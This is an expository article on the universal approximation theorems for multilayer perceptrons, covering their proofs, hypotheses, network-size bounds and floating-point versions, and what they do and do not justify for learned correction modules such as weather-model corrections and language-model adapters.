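# Universal approximation by multilayer perceptrons, and what it justifies in learned correction modules

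## Multilayer perceptrons and learned corrections to a fixed model

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest kind of neural network. It computes weighted sums of its input numbers, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and may repeat these steps on the results. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that an MLP with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Others then extended the result to nearly every nonlinear function in use, as Scardapane (2024) recounts in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*. These results are called the universal approximation theorems.

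Engineers also take the theorems as reassurance that correction modules will work. A weather centre or an AI lab that has a large model with known faults, and does not want to retrain it, can leave the model unchanged and attach a small network, the correction module, to supply the difference between the model's output and the right answer. The argument, which is partly correct, is that this difference is a function and MLPs can approximate any continuous function, so the small network should be able to learn it.

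### The network and its parameters

The building block is a single unit, or neuron. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as the function σ(w·x + b). Here x is the input, a vector of d numbers, and w is a vector of d weights. The product w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number, and σ is the activation function. An MLP with one hidden layer gives the same input to m such units and adds up their outputs with coefficients a_j:

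N(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), for j = 1, …, m

The number m is the width. Training adjusts only the a's, w's and b's, and the activation function σ stays fixed. A common choice for σ is ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero until its input turns positive and then rises in a straight line. When x is a single number, each ReLU unit therefore adds at most one bend to the graph of N, so the graph consists of straight segments with at most m bends.

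Each hidden unit carries d weights, one bias and one output coefficient, so the network has m(d + 2) parameters. A tiny case shows what they can do. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and ask for 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and for 0 otherwise. No plain weighted sum L can do this, because any such sum satisfies L(0,0) + L(1,1) = L(0,1) + L(1,0), while the task requires 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Two ReLU units are enough:

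N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network outputs 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 − 2 = 0 at (1,1). It has 2 × (2 + 2) = 8 parameters. A network with ten inputs and a hundred units has 1,200.

A deeper MLP feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into another. A layer that turns p numbers into q needs q(p + 1) parameters, so a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of a hundred units and one output has 1,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 11,301 parameters. Without the nonlinear step between layers, two layers would be equivalent to one, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is another weighted sum of x plus a constant.

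### Training and two measures of error

Nobody chooses the parameters of a useful network by hand. Training starts from random values and a set of examples (x_i, y_i), where y_i is the output the network should give for x_i, and tries to reduce the mean squared error

S = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − N(x_i))²

Gradient descent computes the derivative of S with respect to each parameter and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers S. For an output coefficient a_j, the derivative is −(2/n) Σ_i (y_i − N(x_i)) σ(w_j·x_i + b_j), so a_j goes up if unit j tends to be active on examples where the network's answer is too low. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the examples. Scardapane points out that a hidden layer makes the problem non-convex, so there can be several local optima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started.

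The quantity S is an average, whereas the classical theorems concern uniform error, the largest gap between network and target anywhere in the region. The two can differ greatly, though Jeremy Bernstein presented them as equally valid measures of discrepancy in a 2024 lecture at MIT. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a network is almost exactly right except on a stretch of width 0.001, where its error peaks at 1, then the uniform error is 1 but the average absolute error is at most about 0.001. If training drew 500 examples at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them fell in the bad stretch, in which case S is practically zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns more generally that a network can be accurate on average while behaving poorly in regions that contain almost no data. A small uniform error does imply a small average one (if no error exceeds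 ε, the mean squared error is at most ε²), but the converse is false.

Any statement about uniform error also has to name the region of inputs. A ReLU network with one input is linear beyond its last bend, so it cannot stay close to sin(x), which keeps oscillating, or to eˣ, which outgrows every straight line. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) calls it a common misconception that MLPs can uniformly approximate every continuous function on an unbounded space, and gives these two functions as counterexamples for all but specially tailored activation functions. He also proves that one hidden layer is enough to uniformly approximate, over the whole space, any continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin. This result would help with learned corrections if a fixed model's errors faded with distance, but a model is seldom most accurate far from the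 data used to build it.

For a trained network, the region that matters is the one its training examples covered, which is usually smaller than the region in the theorem. Experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that ReLU MLPs become linear along directions from the origin almost as soon as they leave the range of their training data. Other activation functions need to be checked separately. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

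### What makes something a correction module

A correction module sits beside or inside a fixed model, whose own parameters stay as they are. Three design choices define it: what it reads, what it changes, and what examples train it. In the simplest design, which covers a large share of the published ones,

corrected(x) = f(x) + r(h(x))

where f is the fixed model, r is the module, and h(x) is whatever the module reads. That can be the raw input x itself, the fixed model's output, or a hidden state, meaning the vector of numbers the model computes for x at some intermediate layer. If g is the target function, the module's training target is the residual g(x) − f(x).

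*Batched NN 4D-Var* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned correction to the physics-based weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At each time step, an MLP with four hidden layers and 1,214,876 parameters corrects the model's temperature, surface pressure (as a logarithm) and two measures of wind. Its inputs are the current state of a column of air, along with the date, time, latitude and longitude. The MLP is first trained on estimates of the model's past errors. About every twelve hours, the centre combines its latest forecast with new observations, and the amount by which the observations shift the forecast serves as the estimate. This error builds up over many time steps, but the MLP acts at each one, so the team scales its output down in proportion, which assumes that errors grow linearly. A second training phase then tunes the parameters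 so that the corrected model's forecasts match observations directly. The correction increases computation by less than 3%.

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) adds a learned correction to Qwen3, a family of open-weight Chinese models that often assign low probability to true statements on topics such as the Tiananmen massacre. The module takes the hidden state after the last layer, a vector h of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version, and replaces it with h + adapter(h). The adapter compresses h to 64 numbers and expands it again, using 3 × 64 × 4,096 = 786,432 parameters. It is a gated variant of the MLP, in which each hidden unit passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Training raises the probability of a true sentence relative to false alternatives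 on 15 facts, with ten general-knowledge facts as anchors to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

Sanchez's module changes a hidden state, but it still fits the additive form. The model multiplies its last hidden state h by a matrix U to get one score per vocabulary item, so the new scores are U(h + adapter(h)) = Uh + U adapter(h), the old scores plus a correction. This works only because there is nothing nonlinear between the module and the scores. If the module is deeper inside the network, the layers above it transform its change in complicated ways, and the residual g(x) − f(x) no longer directly gives the output the module should produce.

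Many modules sit deeper in the model. The adapter design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) places small bottleneck networks between the layers of a language model. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the standard formula as W_up ψ(W_down h) + h, where ψ is the activation function. The h is added so that a module with near-zero weights leaves the model almost unchanged at the start of training.

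Other corrections take the fixed model's output as their input. In *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (2021), Kochkov, Smith and colleagues ran a fluid simulator on a coarse grid. In one of their designs, they corrected the velocity field v at each step to v + LC(v), where LC is a convolutional network (one that applies the same small computation at every point of the grid). Their training examples came from a simulation that was much finer and took more computation. A correction can also change a term in an equation. In *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026), tiny MLPs, each with three inputs, adjust the update rules of a classical algorithm that locates activity in the brain. Their last layer starts at zero, so before training the method is identical to the classical one.

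A correction module need not be an MLP. *LARC* (2026) describes a correction h + BAh, where the matrices A and B have 12,288 entries in total and there is no activation function. This correction is always linear in h, so universal approximation does not apply to it. If it works, the reason must lie in the problem or in the fixed model.

### The argument for correction modules

Written out, the case for expecting an MLP module to work goes like this:

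1. The fixed model f is wrong on some inputs: f(x) differs from the target g(x).
2. The error g(x) − f(x) is itself a function of x.
3. MLPs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes.
4. So a small MLP, trained on examples of the error, can learn it, and adding its output to f repairs the model.

Step 3 requires the error to be continuous and the region to be bounded, but step 2 mentions neither. The module's input, h(x), may also omit information that x contains. If two inputs give the same h but need different corrections, no module of any size can correct both. A similar problem arises in weather modeling even when the module reads the model's full state, because the same coarse-grid state can precede different weather depending on details too small for the grid. The best available correction is then an average over these possibilities.

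The larger jump is between steps 3 and 4, where "small" and "learn" first appear. Cybenko's proof puts no limit on the width, and Scardapane notes that for some classes of functions the number of units required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even if the network is large enough, training might not find a good solution, or might find one that fits the examples but fails on new inputs. Bernstein asked his students roughly the same three questions, which were whether a good network exists, whether they can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data.

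They correspond to three pieces of one quantity. Let R(r) be the corrected model's average squared error on new inputs, with module r, and S(r) the same average over the training examples. Write min R and min S for the lowest values that any module of the chosen size can reach, and r_T for the module that training returns. Then

R(r_T) = min R + [S(r_T) − min S] + [R(r_T) − S(r_T) + min S − min R]

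The right-hand side cancels down to R(r_T), so this is exact. The term min R is the approximation error, the lowest error the architecture allows. The first bracket measures how far training fell short of the best fit to its own examples, and the second is the error from training on a finite sample instead of the whole range of inputs. A universal approximation theorem concerns only min R, which can be lowered towards whatever limit the module's inputs impose by widening the module. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) raises the same objection to people who cite universality in reply to sceptics about machine intelligence.

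A bug in Sanchez's project isolates the first bracket. Every early experiment on the Tiananmen-style facts failed, whatever the adapter, learning rate or length of training, because a programming pattern in Apple's MLX software silently returned zero gradients. After the fix, the adapter fitted all 15 training facts in under 50 steps. Good parameters had existed all along, but training could not move towards them without usable gradients. A bug is an extreme case, but *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (2020) reports that properly trained networks also did relatively poorly on functions for which strong approximation theorems hold.

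*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) treats the finite sample as a limit on any algorithm, since the best approximation that exists can be better than any that can be computed from a finite number of samples. The weather module illustrates the problem. In one experiment, Farchi and colleagues trained the MLP on the observations of 2024 in chronological order, updating it after every 48-hour window. Forecasts launched along the way had over 10% less error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, out to three days. Those forecasts had an unfair advantage, because each window included observations from after the forecast began. On 2025 data, the same networks did worse the longer they had trained. The researchers then used the same architecture, with its 1,214,876 parameters, but took the windows in random order and averaged the updates over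 several windows at a time. The resulting corrections consistently improved the forecasts for 2025.

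## What the universal approximation theorems say and why they hold

Step 3 is the only step in the argument for correction modules that has a proof. Mathematicians took about four years to bring the result to its final form, so several versions of it are in use.

### From sigmoids to every non-polynomial function

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to within any chosen uniform error, provided that the activation function σ is continuous and sigmoidal and that the number of units and the size of the weights are unrestricted. Sigmoidal here means that σ(z) tends to 0 as z → −∞ and to 1 as z → +∞. The usual example is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

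In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White independently reached a similar result in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989). Their "squashing functions" also run from 0 to 1 and never decrease, but they may jump, so hard thresholds are included. The result holds on any compact set and for any number of hidden layers. For targets that are not continuous, they proved the weaker result that some network is within ε of the target except on inputs whose total probability is below ε. They also proved that n units can reproduce any n input-output pairs exactly. They concluded that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. This is still a fair checklist for a correction module that doesn't work, although "inadequate learning" covers problems as different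 as a bad optimiser and a shortage of examples.

ReLU is not a squashing function, because it grows without limit. The difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is one, though, so ReLU networks are universal too, at the price of twice as many units. Hornik (1991) showed that any bounded, continuous, non-constant activation function will do. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then dropped the requirement that it be bounded and found exactly where the line runs. For a continuous activation function σ, their theorem is:

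If σ is not a polynomial, then for every number of inputs d, every compact set K of inputs, every continuous target g on K and every ε > 0, there exist a width m and parameters a_j, w_j, b_j such that |g(x) − N(x)| < ε for every x in K. If σ is a polynomial, this is false.

Their own version also allows σ to have jumps, if there are not too many. Lecture notes often credit the non-polynomial version to Cybenko, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) is one example.

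If the activation is a polynomial such as σ(z) = z², every unit is a quadratic function of the inputs, and so is any sum of units. A quadratic in ten inputs has 66 coefficients, so adding units beyond 66 does not enlarge the set of functions the network can compute.

### The width comes last

In the theorem, the width m is chosen after the target and the error ε, so it may depend on both. For ReLU networks, no single width works for every target, even with one input. For example, a network with 100 ReLU units has at most 101 straight pieces, so it can cross zero at most 101 times. The function cos(102πx) alternates between 1 and −1 on [0, 1] and changes sign 102 times. Any network with 100 units therefore has the wrong sign, or is zero, at one of the peaks or troughs. Its error there is at least 1, so its maximum error is no better than that of a network that outputs 0 everywhere.

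People who build correction modules usually fix a width first, such as the 64 in Sanchez's adapter, and then train. The theorem gives no guarantee for a width fixed in advance.

Leshno and colleagues note an exception for functions of one variable, where a single unit is enough if σ is suitably chosen. A countable list of functions, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients, can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval. One can build σ by placing their graphs over that interval side by side along the number line, and the weight and bias then only have to select the right stretch. Such a network would be impractical to train, but it shows that width measures complexity only when σ is fixed and simple.

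### A network built from straight segments

For one input and ReLU units, the theorem has a proof that produces the network. Take a continuous target g on an interval [a, b] and split the interval into n pieces of length h, with endpoints x_0, …, x_n. Mark the points (x_i, g(x_i)) on the graph and join neighbours by straight lines. If s_i is the slope of the i-th line, the joined-up graph is

N(x) = g(a) + s_1 max(0, x − x_0) + Σ_i (s_{i+1} − s_i) max(0, x − x_i), for i = 1, …, n − 1

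The first unit gives the sum slope s_1. At x_1 the next unit switches on and adds s_2 − s_1 to the slope, making it s_2, and the same happens at each later kink. This takes n units, one for the start and one for each kink. If g(a) is not zero, one more unit with weight 0 and bias 1 supplies the constant.

Because g is continuous on a closed, bounded interval, there is a spacing h such that g changes by less than ε over any stretch of length h. Between two neighbouring marked points, N(x) is a weighted average of the values of g at those points. Both values are within ε of g(x), so N(x) is also within ε of g(x). This completes the proof for one input and ReLU.

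If g has a second derivative, one can also say how small h must be:

error ≤ h² · max|g''| / 8

To see where this comes from, consider one piece, from p to q = p + h. The error e = g − N is zero at both ends. Pick a point x between them, and choose the constant c so that e(t) − c(t − p)(t − q) is also zero at t = x. This function of t has three zeros, so its first derivative has at least two and its second derivative has at least one, at some point t*. Since N is straight on this piece, g''(t*) = 2c. Hence e(x) = ½ g''(t*)(x − p)(x − q). The absolute value of (x − p)(x − q) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4.

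Take sin x on [0, 2π] with error 0.01. The second derivative of sin x never exceeds 1 in size, so h²/8 ≤ 0.01 is enough, which means h ≤ 0.283. The interval has length 6.283, so 23 pieces do it, with h = 0.273 and an error of at most 0.0093. With 22 equal pieces the error at the top of the curve is 0.0102, just too large. The network is

N(x) ≈ 0.988 max(0, x) − 0.271 Σ_i sin(ih) max(0, x − ih), for i = 1, …, 22

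This network was constructed without training. Its error falls with the square of the spacing, so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about ten times as many pieces (223). Halverson illustrates the corresponding construction for sigmoids. A unit with a very large weight is nearly a step function, the difference of two steps is a bump, and a row of bumps with the right heights approximates sin x.

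With several inputs, a single unit depends only on one weighted sum of them, so the question is whether functions of one weighted sum each can add up to anything. They can, and Leshno and colleagues use this known fact to reduce the whole theorem to the case of one input. Multiplication is a good example:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Each term is a function of one variable, so the straight-segment construction applies to both. For x and y between 0 and 1, five segments per square keep the error in the product within 0.01, because the segments lie above both curves and their errors offset each other in the subtraction. This takes eleven ReLU units, including one for a constant. How the count grows with the number of inputs is a harder question.

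### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko's proof covers any number of inputs at once and builds nothing. He supposes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose some continuous function g on the cube stays at least a fixed distance from every network. The functions that networks compute form a linear space, since the sum of two networks is another network. A plane in ordinary space that passes through the origin has a perpendicular direction, and measuring along it gives 0 for every point of the plane and something else for points off it. The Hahn-Banach theorem supplies the same thing here, a linear measurement L with L(N) = 0 for every network N but L(g) ≠ 0.

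2. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such measurement is an integral, L(f) = ∫ f dμ. Here μ is a signed measure, which spreads positive and negative weight over the cube. Since a single unit is a network, ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ = 0 for every w and b. In other words, μ is invisible to every unit, though μ itself is not zero.

3. Now make the units steep. Replace w by λw and b by λb + φ and let λ grow. The unit tends to 1 on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, to 0 on the other side, and to σ(φ) on the hyperplane itself. In the limit, μ(half-space) + σ(φ) μ(hyperplane) = 0. This holds for every φ, and σ(φ) takes different values, so both the half-space and the hyperplane have measure zero.

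4. That would settle it if μ were positive, but positive and negative weights could still cancel within every half-space. So fix a direction w. The difference of two half-spaces is a strip across the cube, and every strip at right angles to w has measure zero. Sums of strips approximate any bounded function of w·x, so the integral of every such function is zero, including cos(w·x) and sin(w·x).

5. Those integrals, for all w together, make up the Fourier transform of μ. Only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere. So μ = 0, hence L = 0, which contradicts L(g) ≠ 0.

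Step 2 is easier to picture in a case where an invisible measure does exist. Put weight +1 on the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of the unit square and −1 on (0,1) and (1,0), then add up a function's values at the corners, each multiplied by its weight. The total is zero for every weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, but −2 for the function from the earlier two-input example, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Since the sizes of the four weights add up to 4, every weighted sum plus a constant must miss that function by at least 2/4 = 0.5 at some corner. Cybenko's argument shows that no such measure exists when the units are sigmoidal.

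The proof assumes that g cannot be approximated arbitrarily well and derives a contradiction, so it gives no weights or width and no method for computing them. In *Geometric separation and constructive universal approximation with two hidden layers*, Sung (2026) makes the same criticism of the standard proofs in general. Cybenko wrote that he had addressed only existence, and he suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

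The 1993 proof by Leshno and colleagues is more constructive. Suppose σ is smooth but not a polynomial, and the network has one input x. Then [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network with two units, and it tends to x·σ'(wx + b) as h shrinks to zero. At w = 0 this limit is x times the constant σ'(b). Repeating the step k times gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. For each k, this derivative is nonzero at some b, because otherwise σ would be a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and hence every polynomial, as closely as desired. By Weierstrass's theorem of 1885, polynomials can do the same for every continuous function on a closed interval. If σ has corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth it by averaging it over small shifts.

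Hornik, Stinchcombe and White use cosines in their proof. Sums of products of cosines can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, and the identity cos a cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)] turns every product into a sum. They then approximate a single cosine on a bounded interval by combining squashing units into a staircase with many small steps.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

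A network with a continuous activation function is continuous, so it cannot follow a jump. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, any such network is wrong by at least 0.5 right next to the jump. Cybenko shows that, for any closed region, some network correctly classifies whether x lies in the region, except at points outside it within a distance ε of its edge. Jumps are not unusual for correction modules. A fixed model that contains an if-then rule can have a residual that jumps wherever the rule switches, even if the true answer varies smoothly.

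The set of inputs must be bounded, as the example of sin x on the whole line showed, and it must also be closed. For example, 1/x is continuous on the interval (0, 1] but unbounded there. Any network with a continuous activation function is bounded on this interval, so the uniform error is infinite for every width.

Leshno and colleagues show that the theorem fails without biases. With σ = sin and no biases, every unit sin(wx) is 0 at x = 0, so no weighted sum of them can approximate cos x, which is 1 there.

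The network must also be able to grow. The classical theorems let the width grow at a fixed depth. Depth can grow instead, but only if the layers are wide enough. Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, quote a theorem by Kidger and Lyons that d + q + 2 units per layer are enough for d inputs and q outputs. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that with ReLU, tanh or any other monotonic activation function, at least d + 1 units per layer are necessary, however deep the network. For one input, this is because a network with one unit per layer is a composition of monotonic functions, so it is itself monotonic and cannot approximate a function that rises and then falls.

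Real modules often fall below this threshold. Sanchez's adapter takes 4,096 numbers as input but forms only 128 weighted sums of them, so there are at least 3,968 independent directions along which its input can change without affecting its output. Training cannot make it a universal approximator on its full input space. It can still work well if the correction depends on only a few directions, which is determined by the fixed model and its errors.

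### Exact arithmetic

All of these proofs use real numbers with unlimited digits, and computers don't. The recipe of Leshno and colleagues shows how much can go wrong. With the logistic σ, three units give x² as

[σ(1 + hx) − 2σ(1) + σ(1 − hx)] / (h² σ''(1))

For h = 0.0001, the factor outside the brackets has a magnitude of about 1.1 × 10⁹. Single precision (32-bit) stores each σ value with a rounding error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, which the factor turns into an error of about 30 in a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1. A larger h reduces this error for x², but the formula for x¹⁰ divides by h¹⁰, which means multiplying by ten billion even at h = 0.1.

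*Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) relies on older theorems by Stinchcombe and White and by Pinkus showing that, with suitable activation functions, networks remain universal approximators even if all weights and biases inside the units stay close to zero. The output coefficients then have to magnify tiny differences, which rounding destroys.

So the networks that computers run need a separate theorem, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. Let f be any function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, continuous or not. For most activation functions in use, including ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid, some floating-point network outputs exactly f(x), rounded to the nearest floating-point number, at every floating-point input x in the cube. The theorem covers the usual 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats.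 They also published their construction as a Python program.

This result is stronger than the classical theorem because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, about 2.1 billion in single precision, so the network has only a finite table to reproduce. Every function on a finite set of inputs is continuous.

Hwang and colleagues show that the identity activation, σ(z) = z, is universal in floating point, although in exact arithmetic it gives only weighted sums. Rounding makes the computation nonlinear. For example, (x + 1) − 1 should return x, but in single precision it returns 0 for every x between 0 and about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so it acts as a crude threshold. Conversely, an activation function that is flat across the whole floating-point range and rises only beyond it can be universal for real numbers but not on a computer. Networks copied from older proofs can also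 fail. One standard four-unit ReLU block computes the smaller of two numbers in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it gives the wrong answer when one number is 1 and the other is so small that adding it to 1 changes nothing.

The 2025 theorem still assumed that the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds every activation value correctly. Graphics chips add in whatever order is fastest and compute activation functions with small errors. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, removed both assumptions, allowing any order of addition and bounded errors in the activation functions. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) shows that a network can match almost any floating-point function together with the gradients that the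 software computes for it. For the simpler fixed-point formats of small devices, *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2024) gives a condition for universality that is necessary and sufficient for a broad class of activation functions.

Finite precision therefore does not rule out a correction module in principle. But these theorems only prove that a suitable network exists, and a network that stores a table of billions of entries is far larger than one with 64 hidden units.

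### Polynomials, Fourier series and kernels are universal too

Weierstrass's theorem predates neural networks by more than half a century, and Stone extended it to several variables in 1937. Polynomials are thus universal approximators in the same sense as in the MLP theorems. Networks with polynomial activation functions are still not universal, because widening a network doesn't raise the degree of the polynomials it computes, and Weierstrass's theorem requires the degree to rise. Cybenko points out that sums of sines and cosines are also universal, as are sums of exponentials e^(c·x).

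The approximation result for exponentials extends to a popular kernel method with little extra work. Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input x and stored points c_j, and a common measure of similarity is the Gaussian e^(−|x − c_j|²). This factors into e^(−|x|²) · e^(2c_j·x) · e^(−|c_j|²). The first factor is the same for every stored point and the last doesn't depend on x, so approximating g by Gaussians is the same as approximating g(x)·e^(|x|²) by exponentials. Decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes and assign one value to each, can also approximate a continuous target as closely as desired if the boxes are small enough.

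Universality cannot favour MLPs, then, because the competition has it too. What separates the families is how well each suits a particular target. For sin x on [0, 2π] the construction above took 23 ReLU units. With t = (x − π)/π, the polynomial

−3.091t + 4.751t³ − 1.667t⁵

stays within 0.008 of sin x over the same interval, and it has three coefficients. A Fourier series needs one term and makes no error at all. For |x| on [−1, 1] the ranking flips: two ReLU units are exact, whereas a polynomial needs a degree of about 28 to get within 0.01. The smoother the target, the better polynomials do. Morrow and colleagues quote Jackson's theorem of 1930, by which the error of the best polynomial of degree n shrinks like 1/n² for a target with a bounded second derivative and like higher powers of 1/n for smoother ones. Equally spaced straight segments stay at 1/n² however smooth the target is.

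Universality also does not determine which models have lower error in practice. Morrow and colleagues tested a hybrid that applies tanh to a learned polynomial of the inputs, which can achieve universal approximation through either more units or a higher polynomial degree. Across more than 16,000 trained models on problems with one, two and ten inputs, the hybrid frequently had lower error than ordinary MLPs with similar numbers of parameters, and its results varied less between training runs. For tabular data, Chi (2025), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, cites a 2022 study in which tree-based models consistently beat MLPs. Chi suspects that training does not find the best network, whereas the approximation theorems assume that the best network is used.

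### Constructive versions

Recent work aims to replace existence proofs with explicit networks. Chi's approach ties the theorem to a training procedure. The units are thresholds that each take input from at most two others. Training uses no gradients, but repeatedly tries random candidates for each unit and keeps one if it reduces the error by enough. With unlimited data, a network with p inputs and 2 + ⌈log₂ p⌉ hidden layers (six for ten inputs) can approximate any measurable target, in an average rather than a uniform sense. With a finite sample, the probability that training has reached the best network for that sample tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows. Chi bounds the number of rounds only in an example where the true relationship is linear, so in general training may take a very long time to reach that network.

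Sung's construction is geometric and bounds the error uniformly on any compact set, using two hidden layers of ReLU or sigmoidal units. The building block is a well, a function that is zero near a chosen point p and close to 1 away from it. With one input, four ReLU units make a well. With n inputs, adding up one well per coordinate gives a lopsided function, because a point far from p along only one axis raises only one of the n terms. Sung averages many rotated copies of this sum to make the well nearly round. To separate two disjoint compact sets A and B, he covers B with finitely many wells, and the second hidden layer combines them into a function that is high on A and lower on B.

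Repeated corrections then approximate the target. Each round takes the remaining error, separates the places where it is high from those where it is low, and adds a function that shrinks the gap between them. In principle, one could carry out every step by hand. Sung concedes that the width can be very large and does not offer the method as a practical algorithm. The rotations alone make it impractical, because in ten dimensions they form a 45-dimensional space. A grid with only ten steps in each direction of that space has 10⁴⁵ points, and a single well needs a rotated copy for each point.

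## How large an approximating network has to be

In the universal approximation theorems, the width can depend on the target function, so any statement about network size must first restrict the targets. The simplest restriction is a limit on how steep they are.

### Counting cells on a grid

Suppose the inputs are d numbers between 0 and 1, and the target g has slope at most 1, meaning that g changes by at most t whenever no input changes by more than t. Cutting each axis into 1/ε equal parts divides the input cube into (1/ε)^d cells of side ε. We can store the value of g at one point of each cell and use it as the answer for the whole cell. Every input is within ε of its cell's chosen point in each coordinate, so the error is at most ε.

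For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the table needs 10^10 cells, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Storing the value at the centre of each cell allows cells of side 0.2 with the same error, which reduces the count to 5^10 = 9,765,625. With 20 inputs, the count is about 95 trillion. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, describe ReLU networks with two hidden layers that imitate such a table, on average over the cube, using a number of units proportional to the number of cells.

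A network might need far fewer numbers than a table, but the following example limits the saving. The ten-dimensional cube divides into 9,765,625 cells of side 0.2, and each cell can hold a pyramid of height 0.1 that points either up or down and falls to zero at the cell's edge. Each choice of directions gives a function of slope 1, and there are 2^9,765,625 choices. Any two of these functions differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no single network can be within less than 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own parameter setting, and the parameters must hold at least 9,765,625 bits, or 305,176 single-precision numbers. This bound applies to every architecture and every way of choosing the weights.

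### Smooth targets

Smoother targets need fewer parameters. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound for methods whose parameters vary continuously with the target. As Yarotsky (2016) states it in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, such a method needs at least about ε^(−d/n) parameters to approximate, within error ε, every function of d variables whose derivatives up to order n are bounded by 1.

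A short proof for slope 1 uses functions made by scaling each pyramid by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one pyramid at full size. If the method has fewer parameters than there are pyramids, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that any continuous rule for choosing the parameters assigns the same ones to some such function f and to its mirror image −f. The network then computes the same thing for both, but f and −f are 0.2 apart at the centre of some pyramid, so its error on at least one of them is at least 0.1. If n derivatives are bounded, a bump of width w can only be about w^n high. Bumps of height ε therefore need cells about ε^(1/n) wide, and there are about ε^(−d/n) such cells.

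For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10^10 parameters at n = 1, 100,000 at n = 2 and 100 at n = 5. These figures leave out a constant that depends on d and n and can be enormous. Yarotsky proved that ReLU networks with about log(1/ε) layers achieve the rate ε^(−d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. His construction multiplies local polynomials by bumps on a grid, and for d = 10, n = 2 and ε = 0.1 his formulas give about 10^32 small subnetworks. Later proofs have smaller constants, but *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the width in the ReLU theorem it relies on still contains a factor of 3^d, which is 59,049 for ten inputs.

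### Fewer weights that jump

A network can be smaller if it need not depend continuously on the target. For single-input targets with slope at most 1, Yarotsky builds a ReLU network with four hidden layers and on the order of 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, fewer than the order of 1/ε that continuous methods need. The network computes a coarse outline of the target, then fills in each stretch with one shape from a small catalogue of zigzags, each of which needs to be built only once. A tiny change in the target can switch a stretch to a different shape and so change the network's connections.

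The saving is much larger with more inputs. Yarotsky shows that ReLU networks need at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights when the weights need not depend continuously on the target function. This exponent is half the previous one. Mukherjee and Talukdar quote a 2021 theorem by Kohler and Langer that reaches it with networks of fixed width. The depth grows like M^d while the error falls like M^(−2n), where M is the number of grid steps per axis. For ten inputs, slope at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the number of weights drops from 10^10 to 10^5, ignoring constants.

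The lower bound of DeVore and his colleagues implies that the weights of these networks must change discontinuously as the target varies. Two almost identical estimates of a fixed model's error may therefore require very different modules. The weights also need more precision. The pyramids require 9,765,625 bits, so 100,000 weights would need about 98 bits each, about three times the 32 bits of single precision.

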